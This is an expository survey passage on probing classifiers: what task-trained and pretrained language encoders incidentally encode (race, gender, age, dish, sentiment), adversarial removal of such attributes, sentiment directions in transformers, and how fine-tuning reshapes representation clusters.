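Across four encoders and all three properties, keeping the property constant in the encoder's training data never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probe could extract the property even though the training task gave no reason to represent it, which is called incidental encoding. The control isn't perfect, because the rules that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time. Some present-tense sentences probably remained, but they would have needed an unusually large influence to produce almost the same accuracy as a fully mixed sample.

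The encoders in the table started with GloVe word vectors, pretrained on a large collection of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to 63.8% with mixed tenses and 63.1% with only the past tense. About 20 of the 33 points above chance therefore depended on the pretrained vectors. Pretraining can place an unfamiliar past-tense verb near past-tense verbs the probe has already seen, which random vectors can't do.

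The remaining 13 points may not involve any grammar. Conneau and colleagues' word-frequency classifier showed that the other words in a sentence also indicate its tense, so an imprecise record of which words occurred could be enough to reach 63%. This experiment has no untrained encoder for comparison, so we can't tell whether training created that record or an encoder with random weights would also preserve it.

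Song and Shmatikov found a similar result with faces. They trained networks to recognise gender using only faces of a single race, then trained probes to distinguish four races. The probes were right between 60.8% and 62.0% of the time, compared with 62.2% when the networks were trained on faces of different races. Always guessing the most common race would be right 42.5% of the time.

### A meaningless letter

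Natural sentences contain many related clues, so Ravichander and colleagues also made an artificial task using strings of up to 30 *a*s and *b*s. The task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They then inserted a *c* at a random place after the first letter in half of the strings. For example, *abba* and *abcb* match because both start with *a*, and the *c* doesn't affect the answer.

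A recurrent network with a state of 200 numbers classified every pair correctly. From its final state, a probe correctly predicted whether a string contained a *c* 90.3% of the time, against 50.2% for guessing. The network used no pretrained word vectors, and the letter occurred at random, independently of the label. Reading the *c* changed the network's state, and the loss did not push the network to undo that change.

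Ravichander and colleagues then varied the size of the state from 600 numbers down to 10. The network did the task about equally well at every size, but the *c* became harder to extract as the state shrank. A small state leaves less room for information that the task doesn't need. The size of the probe made no consistent difference.

The letter *c* became easier to detect when it was useful. In another version, both strings contained a *c* exactly when they matched, so the network could use that letter instead of the first letters. The probe then detected the *c* every time.

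### Three reasons why a property can survive

These experiments suggest three reasons why a sentiment vector might contain information about the dish. The encoder may get it from pretrained word vectors, in which "ramen" and "pizza" already differ in many ways. The encoder may also have spare capacity, as in the letter task. Finally, the dish may be correlated with something that helps predict sentiment.

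Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured the effect of correlation with the label. They trained a recurrent network on 166,000 tweets to predict whether the emojis they had removed from each tweet were positive or negative. They also had an estimate of each writer's race. Another model had derived this estimate from location and wording, so it partly measures dialect.

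When both groups had written equally many positive tweets in the training set, a probe on the sentiment vectors identified race correctly 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy rose to 73.5% with a second training set, in which one group had written most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. The researchers trained and tested this probe on balanced tweets, so it couldn't have gained by guessing race from sentiment. Training on skewed data had made the network's vectors differ more between the two groups.

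A property can also be correlated with useful features without being correlated with the label. Customers praise pizza for a "crispy crust" and ramen for a "rich broth". Suppose a convolutional network has one filter for each phrase, so a good pizza review has the vector (1, 0) and a good ramen review has (0, 1). If the head gives both entries a weight of 1, the two reviews get the same positive score, but a probe that subtracts one entry from the other can identify the dish. This works even if ramen and pizza reviews are equally positive on average, because the network has learned two different signs of a good review. This example is a small-scale version of Song and Shmatikov's explanation.

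### How much the vector contains

A probe can beat chance and still fall far short of full recovery. The Yelp probe named the wrong author in two thirds of the reviews. If a probe can recover a property only slightly better than by guessing, the vector may reflect its training task almost entirely.

Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, trained recurrent networks on customer reviews from five countries to predict ratings on a five-point scale. They then probed the hidden vectors, which had between 8 and 128 entries, for the reviewers' self-reported gender and age. The best probes for gender were at most 1.2 points better than the majority guess in any country. For age, they were between 0.2 and 10.5 points better.

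In another version, Coavoux and colleagues put two extra tokens at the start of every review, one for the reviewer's gender and one for the age group. In the German and French data, the probes still predicted gender no better than the majority guess, even though it was now in the input, possibly because the recurrent networks had lost this information by the end of the review. In the American data, the probe reached 81.3%, against 63.5% for the majority guess, so the networks don't always lose it.

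A fairer comparison also considers how predictable the property is from the text. Both research groups trained an encoder directly on the property, which gives a practical ceiling. The last column below uses Garg's measure, the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe covers.

| Source | Training label | Property | Majority guess (%) | From the vector (%) | Encoder trained on the property (%) | Share of the gap |
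|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elazar and Goldberg | Sentiment of tweets | Race | 50.0 | 64.5 | 83.9 | 43% |
| Elazar and Goldberg | Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 50.0 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 63% |
| Elazar and Goldberg | Whether a tweet mentions a user | Age | 50.0 | 59.4 | 64.8 | 64% |
| Coavoux and colleagues | Rating of Danish reviews | Age | 58.4 | 63.4 | 78.0 | 26% |
| Coavoux and colleagues | Rating of Danish reviews | Gender | 61.6 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 4% |
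| Coavoux and colleagues | Rating of French reviews | Age | 50.1 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 79% |
| Coavoux and colleagues | Topic of blog posts | Gender | 50.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 | 89% |

The shares range from almost nothing to almost everything, so no single figure describes how much a task-trained vector keeps. A probe can have low accuracy and still recover a large share. The probe for the age of French reviewers was only 60.6% accurate, but an encoder trained to predict age was less than three percentage points better.

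A very large training set can make the vector even more informative. Elazar and Goldberg also tested DeepMoji, an encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis belonged in each. A probe on its vectors predicted race correctly 84.7% of the time, slightly more often than the encoder trained to predict race. DeepMoji was trained on several thousand times as many tweets. Its training label also wasn't independent of race, because racial groups use some emojis differently.

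### Does a probe for age detect age?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) questioned what the probes for age and gender had found. Elazar was one of the authors. They repeated the experiment with networks trained to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, then tested the probes on texts from elsewhere. These are the results for the ordinary networks, without any attempt to remove the property:

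| Test texts | Age (%) | Gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets from the same collection | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| New tweets by 100 other authors | not tested | 50.9 |
| Blogs | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0 | 50.4 |
| Other social media | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The probes did little better than guessing on tweets from outside the original collection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the probes had relied on correlations specific to that collection. For example, if the older users in one collection happen to tweet about a particular conference, a probe can learn to recognise mentions of the conference and appear to detect age. Barrett and colleagues also asked 28 people to judge the gender of the users whose tweets the probes had classified most confidently, and the people couldn't tell.

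This is a good reason to doubt that the vectors contained a general sign of age or gender, but a weaker reason to doubt that they contained something besides the training label. The vectors did contain whatever separated older from younger users in the original tweets. The training label, whether a tweet mentioned someone, couldn't have supplied it, because the researchers had balanced the data. Barrett and colleagues also didn't train new probes on the other texts, so they didn't test whether age and gender could still be extracted there. Stacey and colleagues found with reliability probes that a property may remain extractable in new data while its direction changes. Barrett and colleagues didn't test the result for race in sentiment vectors.

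### Training a property out

If incidental properties survive because the loss ignores them, one could add a term that penalises them. In adversarial training, a small classifier called the adversary learns to predict the property from h at the same time as the main network learns its task. The adversary's weights change to lower its own loss, L_adv. The encoder's weights change to lower

L_task − λ L_adv

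so the encoder improves at the task while making the adversary worse. The number λ sets how strongly the second aim counts. In practice, a gradient reversal layer between h and the adversary multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder.

After training, researchers freeze the encoder and train a new probe. Elazar and Goldberg's results are for race, and Song and Shmatikov's are for authors:

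| Training label | Property | Guessing (%) | Probe before (%) | Probe after (%) | Accuracy on the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | Race | 50.0 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 → 64.7 |
| Whether a tweet mentions a user | Race | 50.0 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 → 81.5 |
| Yelp rating | Author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 57.8 → 56.8 |
| Age of Twitter user | Author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 76.2 → 58.0 |

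Adversarial training removed some, but not all, of the information in every case. It especially hurt the Twitter age classifier, which lost 18 points on its own task while the probe for authors lost only four.

The adversary's own score did not show that information about race remained in the vectors. In the sentiment experiment, the adversary predicted race correctly 49.0% of the time, no better than chance, while a new probe with the same architecture reached 56.0% on the same tweets. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new probe reached 59.7%.

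The four reviews show one way this can happen. Suppose the second entry of h is 0.1 for ramen and −0.1 for pizza, and the adversary has learned that a positive value means ramen. The reversed gradient lowers the entry for ramen and raises it for pizza. If training overshoots zero, the entry becomes −0.1 for ramen and 0.1 for pizza. The adversary is now wrong about all four reviews, but a new probe can get them all right by learning the opposite rule. When the adversary learns that rule too, the encoder can switch the values back. If this cycle repeats, the adversary's accuracy averages about 50%, even though a new probe could identify the dish at almost any point in training.

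Ravichander and colleagues found an extreme case in the letter task. Without an adversary, the probe detected the random *c* 90.3% of the time. With one, it did better at all six values of λ they tried, scoring between 94.5% and 100%. At the highest λ, the adversary was right only 38.9% of the time. Because the question had two equally likely answers, reversing the adversary's guesses would have made about 61% of them right, so the guesses still carried information about the letter.

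Elazar and Goldberg tried stronger adversaries. Using five at once reduced the probe's accuracy for race to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could no longer learn sentiment. They also looked at which tweets the probes still identified consistently, and found that these contained rarer words. A rare word appears in few training steps, so the adversary has few chances to change its vector. To find out which part of the network contributed more, they combined the word vectors of one network with the recurrent layer of another:

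| | Ordinary word vectors | Word vectors after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent layer | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Recurrent layer after adversarial training | 59.3% | 54.8% |

Most of the information about race depended on the recurrent layer, but in the tense experiment the pretrained word vectors mattered most. Changing only the word vectors may therefore remove one property and leave another.

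Information may also become harder to extract without disappearing. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to identify Yelp authors directly from the text, then learned a mapping from the adversarially trained vectors to that network's vectors. A probe identified the author correctly 31.4% of the time with the mapping and 27.3% without it. The mapping recovered most of the 5.8 percentage points of accuracy that adversarial training had removed.

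A property is harder to remove when it helps with the task. Coavoux and colleagues trained networks to recognise the topic of news articles, and tried to keep probes from detecting which well-known people an article named. On one dataset, an adversary took 14.5 points off both the topic accuracy and the probe's F-score, which combines the share of names the probe finds with the share of its answers that are right. An article that names a certain footballer is probably about sport, so removing the name also removes evidence about the topic.

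Coavoux and colleagues also tried to remove everything the task didn't need, without choosing a property in advance. They trained a second network to reconstruct the text letter by letter from h, while training the encoder to make this difficult. If this worked fully, the vector would reflect only its task. On one news dataset, the method lowered the F-score for names by 13.1 points and improved topic accuracy by 5.9. On another, it raised that F-score by 7.8 points. For the customer reviews, none of their methods lowered the probes' average accuracy by more than 2.2 points, but those vectors contained little about gender or age to begin with.

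*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe gave some weight to features other than the intended property, even in a set-up designed to favour it. This is a problem for any method that uses a probe to find what to remove. Training the encoder against such a probe can damage useful features and leave part of the property in place. Methods that edit the vectors after training do not train the encoder against an adversary, but they may still depend on a probe.

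An experiment with a large language model shows that removal can also be limited to one vector. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital notes, then probed for the patient's recorded race. The five groups were equally common, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, a linear probe on the last token's vector reached 23.0% accuracy. Adversarial training on that vector reduced this to 20.3%, but a probe on the average of all token vectors still reached about 32%. After another 800 steps of the same training, accuracy on the last token rose to 22.7%. Adversarial training on the average instead left the average's accuracy at 30.8% or higher.

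### BERT trained on sentiment

Most of the classifiers above are recurrent or convolutional. *DP-Forward* (2023), a paper about protecting private text by adding noise to a network's vectors, includes a test similar to the ramen example on BERT, a transformer. A small neural network, the probe, tried to predict a film's genre from the output of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The probe was trained on longer reviews from a different dataset, so it also had to work on a new kind of text.

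Without added noise, the probe got 68.7% of genres right, compared with 27.6% for always guessing "action". It correctly classified 86% of the comedies, 73% of the action films, 52% of the dramas and 44% of the horror films. If the vector held only a two-way sentiment label, the probe could guess only two of these four genres. Differences in the strength of sentiment might help a little, but they are unlikely to distinguish comedies from action films this well.

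This is strong evidence that a transformer's output can contain much more than the sentiment it was trained to predict. The experiment didn't probe the same model before fine-tuning, so the genre information may have come from pretraining rather than sentiment training. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that language models' hidden vectors also contain information beyond their next-token predictions.

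## Does a model need sentiment labels to encode sentiment?

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network only to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of the 4,096 numbers in its state nevertheless tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

### The sentiment unit

The training set contained over 82 million reviews, or about 38 billion bytes (an ordinary English letter takes one byte). The network read one byte at a time, updated its state and gave a probability to each possible next byte. One pass over the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

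Radford and his co-authors then froze the network and trained a linear probe on its state after the last byte of each text. The probe was 91.8% accurate on single sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). The best earlier system, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2%. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), which announced the work, reports that the probe matched earlier systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples.

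The researchers compared how much each unit of the state contributed to the probe, and one unit stood out. On longer film reviews from IMDB, a threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096 units. The researchers needed labels to find the unit and set the threshold, but those labels never changed the network's weights.

The network also used the unit when generating text. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at 1, the network generated positive reviews, such as one that began "Best hammock ever!" When they fixed it at −1, the reviews were mostly negative, though some still contained praise. They suggest that this praise reflects the training set, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

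They also concluded that this one unit held almost all the information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, found that a classifier did about as well without the unit, and that 100 randomly chosen units did better than the sentiment unit alone. The sentiment unit is therefore a convenient place to read sentiment but not the only one, so the two results can both hold. To see how many weak units can together encode sentiment, suppose each of 100 units equals 0.25 for positive reviews and −0.25 for negative ones, plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of any one unit gives the right answer only 60% of the time, but the sign of their average gives it 99% of the time.

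What the network learned also depended on the texts it was trained on. On Yelp reviews, accuracy rose by only just over one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. With all the labelled examples, accuracy reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used short word sequences. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviewers discuss hospitality and atmosphere, which rarely come up in product reviews. They add that a model trained on novels can't be expected to record the exact sentiment of a review.

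### Why predicting the next word rewards tracking sentiment

Suppose half of reviews open with praise for the food and half with a complaint about it, and all continue "and the waiter was ___". For simplicity, assume the next word is always "friendly" or "rude". "Friendly" follows praise 80% of the time and a complaint 20%. A model that ignores the sentiment of the opening can do no better than give each word a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that tracks the sentiment can reduce the loss to 0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mutual information between the sentiment so far and the next word.

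If w is a word's row in the model's head and b is its constant, the softmax formula gives

log p(friendly) − log p(rude) = (w_friendly − w_rude) · h + b_friendly − b_rude

For the model to give the right probabilities, the log-odds of "friendly" over "rude" must be about 1.39 after praise and −1.39 after a complaint. The vectors for the two kinds of opening must therefore differ along the direction w_friendly − w_rude, and a linear probe with these weights recovers the sentiment. Whenever the next word depends on sentiment, a model that predicts it well makes sentiment linearly extractable at that position.

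*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) treats classification as sentence completion. When a suitable prompt is added to a film review, the probabilities a language model assigns to the next word indicate the review's sentiment. In the paper's experiments, a linear function of the probabilities of a small set of words was enough to classify SST sentences by sentiment and news articles by topic.

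The next word is more likely to be "broth" in a ramen review and "crust" in a pizza review, so representing the dish as well as the sentiment can help a language model predict the next word.

Radford and colleagues leave open why sentiment ended up concentrated in one unit. They suggest that the network's gates, which act on each entry of the state separately, may have made this more likely.

### One direction in transformers

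Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in language models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families. They found sentiment directions, each a weighted combination of many entries in the model's representation. They had not expected a single unit to encode sentiment.

Their prompts followed the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with the adjective and verb either both positive or both negative. The researchers applied five methods to the vectors at the adjective, and each method produced a sentiment direction. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the cosine between any two of these directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, and none had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction.

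To test whether a direction affected the output, they ran the model on one prompt but replaced the vector's value along that direction with its value from a prompt of the opposite sentiment. The last two columns show how often this reversed the prediction of Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights:

| Method | Direction | Uses sentiment labels | Reversed, template (%) | Reversed, SST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
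| Mean difference | From the average negative vector to the average positive one | Yes | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Logistic regression | The weights of a linear probe | Yes | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| K-means | Between the centres of two clusters | No | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Principal components | The direction of greatest variation | No | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| Distributed alignment search | Trained to change the model's output when replaced | Yes | 100.0 | 53.5 |
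| Random | | No | 0.0 | 0.6 |

K-means and principal component analysis could find sentiment without labels because little else varied between the prompts. In a collection of real reviews, the largest differences might be between dishes rather than between positive and negative opinions. The results were also much weaker on real sentences, where only the direction trained to change the output reversed more than half of the predictions. The simpler methods therefore missed much of what the model relied on.

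The direction reflects context as well as the sentiment of individual words. In "You never fail", the vector for "fail" was on the negative side in the early layers of GPT-2 and on the positive side several layers later. The value changed sign between the first and tenth layers in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples of negation, depending on the method.

Tigges and colleagues also found that the models collected sentiment at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of them feels about an invitation. They replaced information from part of the prompt with information from a story with the preferences reversed. Doing this only at the words before the commas reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 38%, and doing it only at the commas reduced it by 37%, even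 though the words were unchanged.

Punctuation mattered more when the answer came later. In a version with full stops after the preferences, replacing the information at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing it at the preceding words. The ratio rose to 1.15 when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each preference.

Tigges and colleagues tested Pythia-2.8B on real text, using SST sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly from a prompt. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing gives 50%, so the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. The model still did better than chance without the sentiment direction, so it probably also used information stored elsewhere.

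### Sentiment and emotion in larger models

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, probed every layer of three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. They tried twelve kinds of probe and six ways of pooling the token vectors. Three datasets of film reviews had positive and negative labels, and a fourth had six emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise. The table compares the best probes with the best of three ways to prompt the same model for the answer:

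| Model and dataset | Best probe, last token (%) | Best probe, any pooling (%) | Best prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, SST-2 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 72.1 |
| 1 billion, IMDB | 90.1 | 94.0 | 69.0 |
| 1 billion, six emotions | 68.3 | 78.8 | 34.8 |
| 8 billion, SST-2 | 95.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| 8 billion, IMDB | 92.7 | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| 8 billion, six emotions | 68.9 | 86.9 | 56.1 |

The small model's vectors contained far more usable information about sentiment than its answers showed. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they learned from thousands of labelled texts while the prompts contained a few examples at most. The probes' scores are also probably slightly too high, because they are the best from many combinations of layer, probe and pooling.

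Pooling made the most difference for emotions. For the largest model, joining the average, maximum and minimum of the token vectors raised accuracy by 18 points over using only the last token's vector. This gain is consistent with much of the information staying at the emotional words or at punctuation.

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive and negative sentiment is clearest in the middle layers, and that the six emotions are clearest in the early ones. The pattern is less clear if the probe can use all the tokens. On SST-2, the best probes on layers 3 and 14 of the largest model differed by less than 0.1 points. The best emotion probe for that model used layer 0, where the model has done little processing, so the probe may mostly have recognised words such as "angry".

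These three models had also been trained to follow instructions, and that training might have included sentiment questions. Di Palma and colleagues therefore tested a version of the smallest model without instruction training. The probe scored 93.1% on SST-2, compared with 94.5% for the instruction-trained version, but its scores on IMDB and the six emotions were slightly higher.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) provide further evidence from five language models that had not been fine-tuned. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a film review's sentiment from the last token's vector. Accuracy levelled off in a group of layers, usually early to middle ones, where the vectors had their highest intrinsic dimension. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe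 how neighbouring vectors differ. In the same layers, probes became worse at detecting which words a sentence contained, though they improved again in later layers. Even before fine-tuning, a dish probe might therefore succeed at one layer and do much worse at another.

A sentiment direction leaves most of the difference between a positive and a negative text unexplained. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to write positive and negative versions of 221 events, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. They ran these texts through instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma and subtracted each negative text's vector from its positive counterpart's. The average difference pointed in nearly the same direction for new events as for the training events (median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975). But in a typical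 pair, this shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

Averaging explains how both can be true. Suppose the shared direction makes up 20% of the squared length of each pair's difference, and the rest points in unrelated directions. Averaging 100 pairs shrinks the unrelated part to 4% of the squared length of the shared part and raises the cosine with the shared direction to 0.98. After removing the shared direction, Du and colleagues could still identify the tone and intended reader more often than with shuffled labels, so the rest of the difference wasn't all noise. When they added a tone direction to Llama's vectors during generation, the tone changed as intended in most comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment.

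In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied finer distinctions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden vectors from its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The direction in which these emotion vectors varied most accounted for 26% of their variance and correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. The second direction correlated with the emotions' intensity at 0.66.

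Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this layout surprising, because simple word embeddings might show it too. Prompts that differ only in a number give stronger evidence that the vectors reflect meaning. When a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, the vector for "terrified" was more active in later layers if the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000. Sofroniew and colleagues also argue that pretraining would produce such vectors because a frustrated customer and a satisfied one write different things next.

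*Where Do Models Find Happiness* (2026) found similar emotion vectors in open models and concludes that they are not specific to Claude's training. The pleasantness direction was more consistent than the intensity direction, which depended strongly on the stories used to find it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* found that emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B are arranged in a V, with neutral ones at the point and positive and negative ones along the arms. The words "okay", "awesome" and "awful" form the same shape in the artificial language that Aitken and colleagues built to explain star ratings. This suggests that some of the structure in label-trained networks comes from how people write about their feelings and doesn't require labels.

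### The untuned model as a baseline

Suppose a linear probe predicts sentiment with 95% accuracy from the representations of a language model fine-tuned on sentiment. A probe on the same model before fine-tuning might have reached 94%, which would mean that fine-tuning added little to the probe's accuracy. An encoder with random weights can't replace the pretrained model as the baseline, because it lacks whatever the model learned in pretraining.

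A comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning should use the same texts, layer, pooling and number of labelled examples for the probe. Accuracy alone can hide a change when both scores are near the maximum. For example, fine-tuning might raise the share of variation along the sentiment direction from 20% to 90% but improve the probe's accuracy by only one point. Measuring how many labelled examples the probe needs, as Voita and Titov's description length does, could reveal such a change.

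Probing only BERT's CLS vector can give the false impression that fine-tuning taught the model about sentiment. Devlin and colleagues warned that this vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. If a probe's accuracy on it rises from 75% to 95% after fine-tuning, the training may have moved sentiment information there from other tokens. Probing the average of all token vectors before and after fine-tuning would help show whether the information was already in the model.

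## What does fine-tuning on one label do to a pretrained model's vectors?

A pretrained model already gives positive and negative reviews different vectors, so fine-tuning on sentiment changes an existing arrangement. Comparing a probe's accuracy before and after fine-tuning shows little about how the vectors moved. Accuracy can also vary between training runs, and Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DirectProbe*, found differences of up to about 8 percentage points for the same kind of probe. They proposed a method of the same name that measures the positions of the vectors without training a probe to predict the labels.

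### Clusters that each hold one label

DirectProbe takes the vectors of labelled examples, such as reviews labelled by dish, and sorts them into clusters:

1. Make every vector its own cluster.
2. Find the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest, and merge them.
3. Check whether the new cluster's convex hull overlaps the hull of any cluster with a different label. If it does, undo the merger and don't try that pair again.
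4. Repeat until no further merger is possible.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Two hulls do not overlap exactly when a flat boundary can separate them. For clusters A and B, this means that some weights w and constant b satisfy

w · h + b ≥ 1 for every h in A, and w · h + b ≤ −1 for every h in B

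Linear programming, a standard optimization method, can determine whether such weights exist. If they do, a support vector machine finds the maximum-margin separator, the boundary with the widest empty gap on either side. The full width of the gap is 2/‖w‖ for the shortest possible w, and DirectProbe uses this width as the distance between the clusters.

In the vectors from the earlier dish probe, the sentiment entry is 1 or −1 and the dish entry is 0.1 or −0.1. DirectProbe finds two clusters with either set of labels, but they are 2 apart for sentiment and only 0.2 apart for dish. In the arrangement where equal signs mean ramen and opposite signs mean pizza, the line between the two ramen reviews crosses the line between the two pizza reviews. Only one of these pairs can merge, which leaves three clusters for two labels. Having more clusters than labels indicates that a linear classifier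 can't separate the labels perfectly.

### Fewer clusters

In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021), the same researchers applied this method to five sizes of BERT. One of their datasets, TREC-50, has 5,452 training questions with 50 labels for their meaning. They counted clusters among the CLS vectors of the last layer, then trained a probe with two hidden layers and tested it on 500 other questions:

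| Model | Entries in h | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 128 | 399 | 51 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| Mini | 256 | 127 | 52 | 74.1 | 88.4 |
| Small | 512 | 113 | 51 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| Medium | 512 | 110 | 52 | 80.7 | 89.8 |
| Base | 768 | 162 | 51 | 85.2 | 90.4 |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest model scattered the questions for each label over about eight clusters on average. Afterwards, every model had almost exactly one cluster per label.

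The number of clusters doesn't predict accuracy well, though. Before fine-tuning, the base model had more clusters than the three middle sizes but the highest accuracy. When Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned the smallest model to label words with their parts of speech, the number of clusters fell from 3,936 to 20, but the probe's accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%. A probe with hidden layers can draw curved boundaries around scattered clusters, so reducing their number helps it less than it would help a linear classifier head.

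The new arrangement is also partly specific to the training texts. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between every pair of labels in the training data and in the test data, then correlated the two sets. For preposition roles in the base model, fine-tuning lowered this correlation from 0.82 to 0.52, and it fell in every other case they could compare. In Hui and colleagues' image classifiers, neural collapse was also much stronger on training images than on new ones. Fine-tuning still raised accuracy on new data in all but one of Zhou and Srikumar's 25 combinations of model and task. The exception was the small model on preposition functions, where accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. That model also had the lowest correlation after fine-tuning, at 0.44.

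### Labels move apart even when they are already separable

For the base model, all the word-level tasks had exactly one cluster per label before any fine-tuning. The high number of dimensions makes this result easier to get. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 769 points however they are labeled, unless the points are in an unusual arrangement. The preposition data had 4,282 training examples and 40 function labels, so an average pair of labels had only about 200 examples, and even random labels would often have been separable.

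Distances are more informative. In *DirectProbe*, Zhou and Srikumar measured the gap between the two closest labels in BERT's last layer, before and after fine-tuning on each task:

| Training label | Smallest gap before | Smallest gap after | Best accuracy before (%) | Best accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition role | 0.78 | 4.23 | 77.5 | 81.6 |
| Preposition function | 0.33 | 2.69 | 86.1 | 88.4 |
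| Part of speech | 0.30 | 0.77 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Relation between two nouns | 0.42 | 4.73 | 86.9 | 90.0 |
| Grammatical link between two words | 0.35 | 1.08 | 91.5 | 94.8 |

The smallest gap could grow while other labels moved closer together, so Zhou and Srikumar also tracked the gap between each label and its nearest neighbour throughout fine-tuning. All these gaps had grown by the end, although some shrank temporarily.

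Fine-tuning changed the arrangement of the clusters, moving their centres in different directions and by different amounts. Multiplying every vector by ten would also have made every gap ten times larger, but it would have left the arrangement the same.

Classifiers also tended to confuse labels that were close together. For preposition roles, 97% of the best classifier's errors confused two labels whose distance was in the lowest third of the range. About half of all label pairs were in that third, so the errors were less concentrated than the 97% alone suggests.

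Zhou and Srikumar find it surprising that training moves the vectors of different labels apart when a linear classifier could already separate them. One reason is that the cross-entropy loss keeps pulling vectors towards their labels even when every prediction is correct. In the first worked example of a sentiment head, moving the sentiment entries from 1 and −1 to 3 and −3 would lower the loss per review from 0.13 to about 0.002. Training can lower the loss by moving the vectors, enlarging the head's weights, or both.

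### One property after three kinds of training

In the clearest comparison of training labels, Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT on one label and probed it for another. The probe's task was to identify a preposition's function, which is roughly the meaning the preposition itself contributes. For example, "in" marks a place in "in Naples" and a time in "in May".

They compared the untuned model with three fine-tuned versions. The first was trained on the same function labels, the second on the related role labels, and the third on part-of-speech tagging. Role labels describe what the preposition's phrase does in the wider situation. In "she works at a bakery", the function of "at" is to mark a place, but its role is to introduce an employer.

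| Fine-tuned on | Function labels further from their nearest neighbour | Function labels closer to it | Average change in the gap | Probe accuracy for function (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | | 87.8 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6 |
| Preposition role | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5 |
| Part of speech | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, including the "in" of "in Naples" and the "in" of "in May". Training on this task moved the prepositions' vectors closer together, shrinking all 40 gaps between functions, and the probe made more mistakes. Role labels usually separate the same prepositions that function labels do, so training on roles widened most of the gaps.

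The gaps between prepositions shrank during fine-tuning, even though the classifier head could have given them all the same tag without that change. This is evidence of the same tendency that ends in neural collapse.

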